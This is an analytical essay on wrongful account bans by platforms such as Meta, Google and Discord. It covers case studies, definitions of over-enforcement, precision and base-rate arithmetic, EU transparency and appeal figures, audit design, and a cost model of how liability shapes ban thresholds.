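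In 2026 Google gave ordinary users a faster way to undo a shutdown, but after a similar complaint in 2018 it had added safeguards for business customers before suspension. Its cloud computing division had shut down a customer's project over "potential suspicious activity", and with it a dashboard that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and dozens of solar plants in eight countries. Google threatened to delete the project if the customer didn't resolve the matter within three business days. After the customer wrote about it, Google stopped automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who pay offline and introduced a delay for established online customers. For everyone else it added a second human review before any suspension, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions* (2018).

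AI agents, which operate accounts on a user's behalf, are making unusual activity harder to interpret. Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, gave an agent access to his company's Facebook pages so that it could publish promotional videos. The agent runs on Muse, a platform owned by Meta. Meta then suspended the pages for about a week. Thomas believes Meta's systems mistook the agent for a hacker, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*. He advertises only on Facebook and says he lost at least $25,000 worth of work.

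Thomas got the pages back after the office of Senator Tim Scott took up the case and a Meta employee contacted him. His $75,000 suit, which the agent helped prepare and file, was still open in late November 2026, according to etailment's *Metas KI-Agent Baby Mia verklagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar* (2026). Thomas is the only source for the explanation. If it is correct, Meta's software accurately detected that something other than the owner was using the pages, and its only error was treating that use as unauthorized.

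### Hijacked accounts

Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. She says everything she posts is family friendly. Hackers had taken over the accounts, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success until the newspaper intervened.

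A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had raised, including Rodney's. That is a fair defence of Meta's newer AI systems, but it doesn't explain why Meta failed to recognise the hijacking when she reported it.

Cheryl Gilson, who owns a printing shop in Massachusetts, describes a similar case, but with less evidence. Meta suspended her accounts in 2024 after what she suspects was an attempted hack. She was still locked out in early 2026 and told Boston 25 News that this had cost her several thousand dollars in sales.

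Hijacking differs from a bad match because the software may have correctly found forbidden material in the account, and the mistake is to punish the owner for it. Better image or text recognition would not prevent this and might lead to more bans of hijacking victims, since it would catch more of what the hijackers post. To protect these victims, a platform has to link the violation to signs of a break-in before it closes the account. Google says it suspends accounts partly to stop hijackers, so signs of a break-in can both justify a temporary lock and clear the owner.

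### The suspensions of LGBTQ accounts

In autumn 2026 the advocacy groups GLAAD, Repro Uncensored and All Out launched a petition calling on Meta to stop wrongly suspending LGBTQ accounts. Repro Uncensored says it has documented hundreds of affected accounts in more than 50 countries, including those of bars, small businesses, journalists and community groups. The Australian outlet QNews has reported on more than 70 Meta account removals in Australia that it describes as verified. The writer of its article on the petition discloses having worked with Repro Uncensored on some of the Australian cases.

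Meta accused several of these users of "human exploitation". According to QNews, the explanation of this label refers to sex trafficking, illegal adoption and slavery. In January 2026 Meta applied it to an event page run by Basjia, a queer performer in Sydney, and closed the page, her personal account and the accounts connected to them. Basjia believes the reason was a post she had shared of a Black woman pole dancing. Rave Temple, a nightlife collective, lost its main account while planning its 2026 events, and its founder lost their personal account within hours. The collective got its accounts back after ten months.

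Meta has not publicly answered the campaign's specific claims in detail. Its denials of a wider problem in 2025 were about false bans in general and came before the petition, so they are not evidence either way about whether the company bans LGBTQ users more often than others.

The campaigners' count has a similar weakness. If even a fair share of the hundreds of cases are genuine, they prove that the problem exists. But showing that Meta's systems treat LGBTQ users worse would require comparing how often Meta wrongly bans them with how often it wrongly bans similar users who aren't LGBTQ. Groups that collect reports from one community cannot make that comparison.

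The petition offers two explanations: automated systems that miss context, and mass reporting by hostile groups. QNews also lists pole dancers, sex workers and harm-reduction groups among those affected, which fits the first explanation and suggests that the software sometimes reacts to dance, nudity or talk of sex, whoever posts it. YouTube, which does not use Meta's moderation systems, also removed Basjia's account for similar reasons, but hostile users could have reported her to both companies. Pole dancing also can't explain why the National Association of People with HIV Australia appears on the list of accounts that Meta removed or restricted. There may be several causes, and only Meta has the records to distinguish them.

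### What a person would have caught in a minute

A reviewer can correct a mistake quickly if the evidence is in the post, but some cases require information from outside the post.

| Case | What would have settled it |
|---|---|
| Pokémon Go videos | A few seconds of the video |
| "Memphis" | Any one of the tweets |
| Grids on Discord | The picture |
| Job listings in Brazil | A call to the employers |
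| Mark's photos | The doctor's or nurse's messages |
| Dunnagan's account | Proof that a real person was using it |
| Thomas's agent | The owner's confirmation that he had authorised it |
| JuneteenthNY | The login history and proof of who owned the account |

Almost anyone reviewing the videos, tweets and grids would have cleared them within a minute. The same is probably true of many of Meta's bans for child exploitation, at least if the cause was a dog, a gym class or a friendly caption. Meta reversed several of these bans after a journalist emailed, apparently without new information from the user. The "Luigi" flags on Reddit were also easy to correct, and a moderator, rather than the software, made the decision.

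Basjia's case is less clear, because a reviewer would immediately see that a pole dancer is not a slave but might still need to know whether the event advertised sexual services. A reviewer who looked at the job listings or Mark's photos for a minute would mostly have been guessing. A text message could have settled Dunnagan's case faster than any reviewer, and Thomas could have confirmed by phone that the agent was his. If the hackers did post abuse material from Rodney's account, a reviewer who looked only at the posts would have seen a real violation and upheld the ban.

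## What over-enforcement means and how much of it there is

A platform over-enforces when it imposes more penalties, or harsher ones, than its own rules would call for if correctly applied. This includes false bans as well as excessive penalties for people who did break a rule. Many bans are easy to classify. Discord's users had posted grids, not abuse material, so their bans were false. Athenia Rodney's case is harder, because the hackers may have used her accounts to post forbidden material.

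### Hard cases for the definition

If the hackers did post such material, they broke the rule through Rodney's accounts. The ban was then both false and over-enforcement, because it shut out a person who had done nothing wrong. A temporary lock to stop the hackers would have been neither, but a lock becomes over-enforcement if the platform keeps the account closed after the owner has shown that it was hacked. An auditor who checks only whether the posts broke the rules would record such a ban as correct, so an error rate may leave out hijacking victims.

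Whether a ban for a joke threat is false depends on the wording of the rule. Meta forbids threats that could lead to death, including images that express "an intention, aspiration or call for violence". Someone who jokingly threatens to murder his brother for eating the last slice of pizza expresses none of these, so a ban would be false. The Oversight Board has found that some political threats are figurative and that Meta should permit them, though it saw nothing figurative in the bullseye posts of the June case. Careful reviewers may disagree about a threat that falls between these examples, and whether the ban was false then depends on whose reading the platform treats as final.

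Punishing a real violation more harshly than the platform's rules prescribe is over-enforcement but not a false ban. An example is software permanently closing an account when the rules call for a 30-day block. A ban that the rules prescribe isn't over-enforcement, even if it is disproportionate. The Board criticised Meta for having no penalty for egregious violations between the ordinary strike system and a permanent ban, and suggested a long but limited suspension where there are mitigating factors. A user whom Meta bans under the present policy despite such factors may have received a disproportionate penalty, but Meta has applied its rules as written.

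When a platform bans an account, it may also ban a linked account that broke no rules. The second ban is correct if the same person owns both accounts and the first ban was correct. It is false if the linked account belongs to someone else, such as a flatmate who shares the rule-breaker's phone.

A ban that was correct when imposed can also become over-enforcement if the account stays closed after the platform drops the rule. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta promised to keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to avoid enforcing "policies that no longer exist".

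Over-enforcement in this sense excludes bans that correctly apply an overly broad rule. If a platform forbids every realistic picture of a wound, it applies its rule correctly when it bans a make-up artist for pictures of latex cuts. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), likewise defines a wrong removal as one that departs from the platform's own standard, not from an outside one. A company could therefore forbid anything remotely risky, enforce the rule perfectly and report no mistakes. Counting false bans will not reveal whether fear of lawsuits leads companies to write rules that are too broad.

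### Why a small error rate can mean mostly wrong bans

Precision is the share of penalties that were correct. If a platform bans 100 accounts and 90 of them broke the rule, its precision is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the system wrongly flags. This can differ greatly from the share of bans that are wrong, though people easily confuse the two. The size of the difference depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that break the rule.

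Suppose a platform has 3 billion accounts, 1 in 10,000 of them is used for a serious offence, and the software catches 95% of those. All these numbers are invented. Then 300,000 accounts are used for serious offences, and the software flags 285,000 of them. The table shows what happens at two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty accounts flagged | 285,000 | 285,000 |
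| Innocent accounts flagged | about 3 million | about 30,000 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 90% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the software clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent accounts. If the platform bans everyone it flags, more than nine in ten of the bans are still wrong, because there are about 10,000 times as many innocent accounts as guilty ones. With b for the base rate, r for recall (the share of the guilty that the system catches) and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

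precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Overall accuracy, the share of accounts the software classifies correctly, is almost no help here. Because 99.99% of this platform's accounts are innocent, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

Precision is much higher when the violation is common. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. If 5% of the accounts on the invented platform are fake, and the software again catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 142.5 million fake accounts and 2.85 million genuine ones. Precision rises to 98% because the software flags far more fake accounts, but it still flags almost as many genuine ones as before.

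A platform that pooled the bans for both violations could truthfully report a precision of 96%, even though most of its bans for the rare offence were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues warn against such pooling and want platforms to calculate error rates separately for each policy, market, language and enforcement method.

The example also assumes that the software checks each account once. If it checks every post and bans an account after one match, the risk of a false ban grows with each post. At a false positive rate of 0.001% per post, someone who posts 200 times a year has a 0.2% chance of being falsely banned that year. Among 3 billion such users, that would be about 6 million false bans. This assumes that errors are random. If they repeatedly affect the same people, fewer users lose their accounts.

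None of this is an estimate for any real platform, since a company can have a person review each match, require a second signal or set a very high threshold. But when a company cites a tiny error rate to defend a rare and serious category of ban, it matters a great deal whether that rate is a share of all users or of the users it banned.

### What the published precision figures cover

In December 2025, Meta began publishing its global precision, the share of its removals that were correct. It reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of that year, so roughly one in ten removed posts had not broken the rules. Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. This figure is much lower because it is a share of all posts, not just removed ones. It can still amount to a lot of posts, since users produced hundreds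 of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million.

Meta said that its rate of mistakes stayed the same in the fourth quarter, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision at the end of the first half of 2026 as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The report calls precision "a measure of over-enforcement", but it is a partial measure because it does not count excessive penalties for real violations.

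These figures concern content, and Meta's integrity reports give no equivalent figure for account bans. The share of bans that are wrong could be lower than the share of removals that are wrong, because a ban for repeated violations usually takes several strikes, and random errors seldom affect the same user several times. It could also be much higher, especially for rare offences that lead to a ban after a single match.

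The DSA also requires platforms to publish accuracy figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these figures from the reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use the European Commission's standard templates. The platforms calculated the figures themselves, and they cover automatically removed content, not bans.

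| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, user content | 86.4% | 0.15% |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the platforms. Taken at face value, YouTube's recall means that its software misses nearly every violation in user content, yet the company reported 99.96% for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues think this contrast raises questions about what the numbers measure. Instagram's 97% also seems inconsistent with the 87% that Meta gave for part of the same period. The 97% is for automated removals in the EU and the 87% is for removals worldwide, which may explain some of the gap, but the companies may also be using the same name for different calculations.

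Agarwal and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy and explain how they calculated them, but doesn't define accuracy. A platform can have reviewers recheck a random sample of removals, or it can report how few of its decisions it reversed on appeal. With the second method, it can improve its score by granting fewer appeals.

Meta's main indicator for the first half of 2025 was the share of what its software had acted on across Facebook and Instagram that it later restored, which it reported as 4.1%. It cautioned that some restorations don't correct errors and some errors go uncorrected. Meta also reported restoration rates for posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. On Instagram they ranged from 6.1% for Spanish to 22.1% for Danish, and on Facebook from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. All 48 rates are above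 4.1%, so the combined figure must include a lot of other material that Meta rarely restores, and it is misleadingly low for Danish or Maltese users.

### Accounts closed, appealed and restored

Meta does publish counts of account bans in the EU. In its DSA report for Facebook, Meta (2025) counted 108.7 million account terminations from January to June 2025, of which it classed 105.4 million as automated. Combined with the Instagram report for the same months, the figures look like this:

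| Platform and ground for the ban | Accounts closed | Appeals | Accounts restored after appeal | Restored per 100 appeals | Restored per 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Account Integrity | 106.3 million | 2.84 million | 0.56 million | 20 | 0.5 |
| Facebook, all other grounds | 2.4 million | 0.96 million | 0.30 million | 32 | 13 |
| Instagram, Account Integrity | 37.2 million | 8.53 million | 2.88 million | 34 | 8 |
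| Instagram, all other grounds | 6.5 million | 3.36 million | 1.72 million | 51 | 26 |

Meta closes so many accounts largely because many of them are fake. It acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Spammers who lose many accounts have little reason to appeal each closure, which may be why appeals on Facebook came to only 3.5% of closures.

The most striking numbers are for Instagram bans on grounds other than Account Integrity, where half of the appeals succeeded and Meta restored about a quarter as many accounts as it closed. Apart from a small category for fraud, Meta does not break these bans down by ground, so outsiders cannot tell how many were for child exploitation and how many were for other reasons, such as a user's age.

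Under certain conditions, the number of bans a platform reverses gives a minimum for how many mistakes it made. If a company reverses a ban on the original evidence, it admits that the ban was wrong, and bans that no one appealed can only add to the number of errors. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a test. Suppose a platform sets a limit of 3% wrong removals and reverses 47,000 out of a million, or 4.7%. It has missed its target, even if a third of the reversals were not admissions of error, for example because staff restored some posts out of goodwill. The people who appeal are not typical, but this affects only how far the true number of errors exceeds 47,000.

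Meta's published data on bans do not meet these conditions. The reversals must belong to the same batch of decisions, but the accounts Meta restored from January to June may have been closed in 2024, so a wave of bans in December could inflate the figure for the following months. The test also excludes bans that the platform reversed because of new evidence, although from the user's point of view those bans were false from the start. People appealing a ban may well have to supply such evidence, for example a video of their face.

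So the 26 restorations per 100 Instagram closures do not prove that at least 26% of those bans were false. But even if only half of the restorations corrected mistakes, and the mismatch in dates made little difference, about one ban in eight would have been wrong. Meta's figures make it hard to believe that Instagram's bans on these grounds are almost always right. On Facebook, false bans could be a tiny share of all bans and still affect hundreds of thousands of people.

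### What the DSA database can and cannot add

The public database of platforms' statements of reasons seems a better place to count bans because it has an entry for each decision. For *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarises earlier findings that social media platforms formally complied but left out many optional details, and that their entries often conflicted with their own transparency reports.

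The newer study by Trujillo and colleagues, which covers 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, shows that these problems persist. More than three quarters of Meta's statements concerned accounts, which would be at least 178 million. Yet Facebook and Instagram classified no statements as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation elsewhere. The Commission's count of fully automated decisions across all platforms may therefore be too low.

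Other platforms' entries are no more reliable. X marked almost all of its statements as involving no automation, although it supposedly acted on the posts the day they appeared. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaching its terms, but the database contains only 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which source is more accurate.

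Even perfect entries would not show which bans were false. The statements include details such as the date, the category and the type of restriction, but an outsider cannot trace them to a particular post or user, so a correct ban and a false one under the same rule would look identical.

### Why complaints and reversals cannot give the rate

The Oversight Board's 750 public comments, the BBC's 500 emails and the hundreds of cases in the LGBTQ petition cover only people who came forward. The 750 comments are very few compared with the tens of millions of accounts that Meta closes in the EU in half a year, but that doesn't show false bans are rare, because most people who lose an account have probably never heard of the Board.

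Collecting more complaints would not solve this. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gathered 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI for *Move Fast and Mend Things*, but they caution that such posts don't represent the wider public, partly because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. They treat the posts as early warnings of problems that need other research, and complaints about bans are best used the same way. Dozens of similar stories about grids can reveal a fault in Discord's software without showing what share of its bans are false.

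Reversal rates are based on far more cases, but they depend heavily on who appeals. Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 bans are false and its reviewers never make a mistake. If 60 wrongly banned users and 60 guilty users appeal, the platform reverses half of the bans it reviews. If 240 guilty users appeal instead of 60, it reverses a fifth, even though the share of false bans is still 10%. Real reviewers do make mistakes, and strict ones lower the reversal rate without making the original bans more accurate.

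We can therefore learn little about bans from the large published totals. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms under the DSA, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, but these decisions concern posts as well as accounts. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of user appeals in the second half of 2025, but that figure also combines posts and accounts.

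Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies in the EU report even higher rates. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the Commission. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Some of these were default rulings, which the Centre makes in the user's favor when the platform fails to send the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

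This matters most for bans because, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply what the Centre needs for an independent review in most disputes over suspended accounts. Meta sent relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account ban cases in the year to March 2026, according to MyJoyOnline. The Centre could judge only about one in fifty of these cases on the evidence, so its decisions on the rest reflect Meta's cooperation more than the accuracy of its bans.

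### What a random audit of bans would need

Measuring the rate of false bans requires re-examining a random sample of all bans, including those that no one appealed. If about 10% of bans are false, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the true rate, even if there are many millions of bans.

An audit should draw a separate sample of bans for each important rule, and distinguish bans after a single violation from bans for accumulated strikes. In a single sample of 1,000 bans on Facebook in the EU, about 978 would fall under Account Integrity and only 22 under everything else. The Oversight Board has asked platforms to publish the number of closed accounts with a similar breakdown, which would let an auditor convert each error rate into a number of people. Meta lists an older recommendation to publish numbers of account restrictions as complete, but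 its EU tables do not separate single-violation bans from bans for accumulated strikes.

The auditors would also need evidence from outside the post, such as login histories and the software's reasons for linking two accounts, and sometimes they would have to ask the account owner. They would need legal permission to view suspected child abuse material, which outsiders generally may not possess. Where the evidence no longer exists, they should report the case as undecided, because counting it as a correct ban would make the platform look more accurate than the evidence shows.

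At least two auditors should judge each case without knowing whether the user appealed or how the platform ruled on the appeal. Some auditors should come from outside the company. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all misread a policy in the same way, in which case the audit will confirm the error. The auditors should apply the rules that were in force at the time, and record separately whether the user broke the rule and whether the rules prescribed that penalty. Otherwise they could count a ban for a minor violation as correct.

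A platform can check an audit against its appeals data. If it reverses more bans than the audit's upper estimate of all false bans, something is wrong, usually a faulty audit or records that don't match. Agarwal and colleagues show that this check rarely detects worsening moderation, because a sound audit will also find more errors and raise its estimate. To hold a platform to a standard, they propose that it publish a target in advance and set it independently of its appeal results, which the DSA does not require.

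Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and reviewers, and that it also audits accounts banned under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. Its integrity reports don't include an error rate from the audits of banned accounts.

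## The argument that liability causes false bans

The idea that legal risk makes companies suppress lawful speech is older than the internet. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only the books they had found time to inspect, and that fear of prosecution would make them drop some lawful ones.

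Legal scholars use the term collateral censorship for cases where a company suppresses other people's lawful speech because it could be punished for carrying unlawful speech. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, credits the term to Michael Meyerson, who used it in 1995 (Balkin, 2018, *Free Speech Is a Triangle*). Most writing on it concerns posts and websites, so explaining why a platform would ban an innocent user takes a few more steps.

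### From Zeran to Balkin

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a hoax advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It listed Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had no part in the hoax, as the person to call. More advertisements followed, and by 30 April Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, including some death threats. AOL's staff repeatedly told him that they would soon close the account used to post the messages. He later sued AOL for taking too long to remove the advertisements.

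In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson of a federal appeals court ruled for AOL, holding that Section 230, an American statute passed the year before, protects online services from defamation claims over messages their users post. He reasoned that if a service became liable as soon as someone complained, its staff would have to investigate every complaint quickly and judge whether the message was defamatory. Because the service could be liable for leaving a message up but not for removing it, it would have a "natural incentive" to remove whatever people complained about. Anyone could then silence a critic just by complaining. A service that screened messages itself would also find more doubtful ones, each of which could expose it to another lawsuit.

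Wilkinson offered this as a prediction, without data on how services behaved, and his ruling removed the very liability he was describing.

Kreimer's *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) extended the reasoning from messages to customers. An internet company earns very little from one more customer, and dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer to defend it. A cautious company may drop a risky customer even if the expected loss from keeping them is no more than the revenue, much as people buy insurance.

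Kreimer also points out that companies often block more than they need to because precise blocking costs more. The owner of a website can edit an offending page, but the company that carries the site may find it easier to block the whole site. When Pennsylvania told internet providers to block about 400 web addresses alleged to contain child pornography, the providers also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites. An account ban is similarly broad, because the user loses everything lawful along with the suspect post.

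Liability makes authors cautious too, but Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that imposing it on companies is worse because a company has less reason than the author to risk liability for a post. The author may want to build a reputation, take revenge or warn other people, and often knows whether the claim is true. The company gets none of those benefits and has many posts to judge in little time. It earns advertising revenue, but removing a few posts hardly changes that.

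*Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (Balkin, 2014) treats collateral censorship as part of a wider change in which governments, which traditionally punished speakers directly, increasingly press the companies that carry speech to police it. In a 2018 essay, Balkin compares the result to the old licensing of printing presses, because a blocked user must wait for an employee or an algorithm to give permission to speak again. The comparison fits an automated ban followed by an appeal fairly well.

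### Four premises

To explain false bans, the liability argument needs four premises:

1. A missed violation costs the platform more than a false ban.
2. Platforms set their thresholds to reduce their own costs.
3. Liability is a large part of those costs.
4. Reviewing accounts before banning them costs a platform more than it saves.

If liability is only a small part of the costs, platforms may still ban too readily, but the law is not the main reason. If human review saves platforms more than it costs, software may flag many innocent users, but reviewers will clear them before they lose their accounts.

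### The cost of each mistake

A false ban might do little harm to a platform with billions of users. Balkin argues that shutting out a very small number of speakers does not damage such a company's business, but that repeated liability for what strangers post might.

The best objection is that customers can punish a company that suppresses too much. Kreimer discusses two versions, both from the law professors Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner. Customers may move to a competitor, and a company could charge risky customers more instead of dropping them.

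Kreimer replies that people choose a service for several reasons at once, lose something when they leave, and often don't know what the company has suppressed. A service funded by advertising also can't add a charge for risk, because it doesn't bill its users. The point about losing something is particularly strong for social platforms, because anyone who leaves Instagram in protest leaves their followers behind. Secrecy matters less, since a banned user soon finds out. But that user has already lost the account, so they can't punish the platform by leaving. Only other people can, and they would have to hear about the ban and believe it was false.

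Some false bans become public, as when Google closed Noah Dunnagan's account. One such case may hurt a company more than thousands of false bans that nobody notices. The threshold for a ban depends on the average harm to the company per false ban, which is probably low as long as very few cases become famous.

### How platforms choose thresholds

A platform's staff may never have compared the consequences of the two kinds of mistake. They may also care about treating users fairly, or keep a threshold that an earlier team chose. Some false bans don't involve a threshold, such as those that a bug at Discord kept in force.

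A defender of the argument can reply that nobody has to do the calculation. If a missed abuser leads to a lawsuit and a false ban leads only to a support request, managers will hear much more about missed abusers, and staff will probably lower the threshold for a ban in response.

That is plausible, but it makes the premise hard to test, because almost any threshold looks sensible under some assumption about costs. When Mark Zuckerberg promised higher thresholds for Meta's filters, he might have decided that wrongful removals had become too expensive, or he might have changed his mind about free speech. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about a general tendency than as an explanation of any one threshold. It doesn't explain false bans caused by bugs, although a company may be slower to fix a bug that costs it little.

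### Where the costs come from

Platforms also have non-legal reasons to remove people. Wu notes that customers may want a service to filter what they see. In 2005 Yahoo closed its user-created chat rooms in the United States after major advertisers withdrew their ads over apparent child sex content, according to a news report Kreimer cites. After the far-right march in Charlottesville in 2017, several internet companies cut off neo-Nazi sites, which Balkin attributes to the companies rather than to governments.

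Immunity is an even more serious objection. Since *Zeran*, American platforms have faced little risk from libel suits over users' posts, so libel law can't explain much of their behaviour in the United States.

The usual reply is that immunity has gaps. Section 230 does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property, and large platforms also operate in countries without such a statute. Governments can also pressure a company without suing it. Only one provider in the Pennsylvania case insisted on a court order, and the state's attorney general issued a press release that effectively accused it of aiding paedophilia. Even complete immunity from lawsuits would not protect a company from such pressure.

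This premise depends more than the other three on the country and the kind of violation. It is most plausible for material that is a crime to carry, such as child sexual abuse material, and much weaker for lawful material that breaks a platform's rules, such as most adult nudity. Even for criminal material, advertisers and parents would probably demand strict enforcement if the law did not require it.

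### The cost of review

Kreimer expects that if distinguishing lawful from unlawful material is expensive, a company will stop trying and block anything that might cause trouble. Wilkinson's reasoning implies that review can create legal risk in addition to the expense of reviewers' wages. If liability depends on what the company knows, a reviewer who looks at a doubtful account and leaves it open may put the company in a worse legal position than if nobody had looked.

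One objection is that many false bans would take a reviewer less than a minute to prevent. Meta closed about 152 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,700 full-time reviewers. But most of those closures were under the Account Integrity policy, and reviewing the other 8.9 million at the same rate would have taken only about 160 people.

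Some cases take much longer than a minute. At ten minutes per account, the work would require 1,600 people instead of 160, which Meta could very likely still afford.

The company may gain very little from reviewing bans, which is a stronger argument against review than the cost of reviewers. If a false ban costs the company almost nothing, preventing one saves it almost nothing, so even a cheap review isn't worth the money.

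### Deriving the threshold

A threshold follows from these costs. Let p be the probability that an account broke the rule, L the platform's loss from a missed violation, and W its loss from a false ban. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing and that, for now, there is no human review.

If the platform leaves the account open, its expected loss is p × L. If it bans the account, its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. A ban is therefore cheaper when

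p × L > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W ÷ (W + L).

Suppose W is 5 and L is 95 (only their ratio matters). The threshold is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%, so the platform bans people who are very probably innocent. Just above the threshold, about 19 of every 20 bans are false. The share of false bans overall is lower, because many banned accounts are much more than 5% likely to be guilty.

If new legislation doubles L to 190, the threshold falls to about 2.6%. If L drops to 5, the same as W, the threshold rises to 50%.

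The platform's calculation leaves out the harm to the banned user, who may lose photos, contacts and income. If that harm is 90, the total harm from a false ban is 95, and the threshold becomes 95 ÷ 190, or 50%. This quantifies the divergence that Wu describes, since the company chooses 5% because someone else bears most of the harm from its mistakes. The 50% threshold isn't necessarily right for society either, because it leaves out the harm to victims of missed violations.

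### Adding human review

Suppose the platform can also pay 3 for a review that is always correct. Review costs less than leaving the account open if 3 is less than 95 × p, which means p is above about 3%. It costs less than banning the account without review if 3 is less than 5 × (1 − p), which means p is below 40%. The platform therefore leaves accounts open when p is below about 3%, reviews those between 3% and 40%, and bans the rest without review.

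The table shows how this changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Platform reviews accounts between | Platform bans unseen above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 5, L = 95, review costs 3 | 3% and 40% | 40% |
| The same, but L = 190 | 1.6% and 40% | 40% |
| W = 5, L = 95, and a guilty account costs 10 if it stays up during review | 3.5% and 13% | 13% |
| W = 20, L = 95, no cost of delay | 3% and 85% | 85% |

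If greater liability only doubled L, the loss from a missed violation, the platform would review more accounts but wouldn't ban any more without review. It bans an account without review when p, the probability that the account broke the rules, is above 1 − c ÷ W, where c is the cost of review and W is the loss from a wrongful ban. That threshold doesn't depend on L.

With W at 5 and L at 95, a review that costs more than 4.75 is never worthwhile. If reviews cost more than that, the platform goes back to banning everyone above 5%, and any increase in liability lowers that threshold further.

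Delay can also narrow the range of accounts the platform reviews. If a guilty account does 10 worth of damage to the platform while it waits for a reviewer, the platform reviews only accounts with between about a 3.5% and 13% chance of being guilty. A law that sets a short deadline or penalises each hour of delay could have this effect. Imperfect reviewers could too. If they wrongly clear one guilty account in ten, the range is 3.5% to 14%. In that case L does affect bans without review, because reviewers' mistakes cost the platform an average of a tenth of L for each guilty account they review.

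Raising the cost of a false ban has the opposite effect. If W is 20 and delay costs nothing, the platform reviews everyone between 3% and 85%. Tushnet (2008) suggests in *Power Without Responsibility* that lawmakers should at least consider ways to deter companies from interfering with lawful speech. Wu also argues that a company should not be immune from a claim that it broke its own promise to a customer, because such a claim was designed for the company and not for the person who wrote a post.

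Business customers may already have this advantage, since Google added safeguards for its cloud customers in 2018. Losing a paying business probably costs Google far more than losing one free account.

The numbers in these examples are invented, but the directions of the effects don't depend on them. Liability for missed violations makes a platform act on accounts at a lower level of suspicion. It leads to bans without review only if false bans cost the platform little and review is expensive, is unreliable, or causes a risky delay. In the first row of the table, review is expensive only relative to the cost of a false ban, which is 5.

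### When a low threshold is right

Some violations are so harmful that a low threshold is right even if it produces many false bans. An adult who uses an account to abuse a child or plan a killing may do irreparable damage, while a platform can restore a wrongly closed account. Missed violations also harm innocent people, as Zeran's case shows. Local police watched his home for his safety, and he couldn't change his phone number because he used it for his business.

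Wu cites several scholars who accept some collateral censorship for this reason. Danielle Citron argues that even a balanced policy will sometimes deter too much and sometimes too little, and that how acceptable each error is depends on the conduct and its potential harm. Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley weigh the social benefit of eliminating a type of misconduct against the drawbacks of making intermediaries liable for it.

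The same formula can justify a low threshold even when it counts the losses of everyone affected. If a missed abuser does 20 times as much harm as a false ban, the right threshold without review is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 5%. This is close to the threshold the selfish platform chose in the earlier example. A platform that fears prosecution may therefore act much like one that cares only about children, so a low threshold is not by itself evidence of a bad motive or a bad law.

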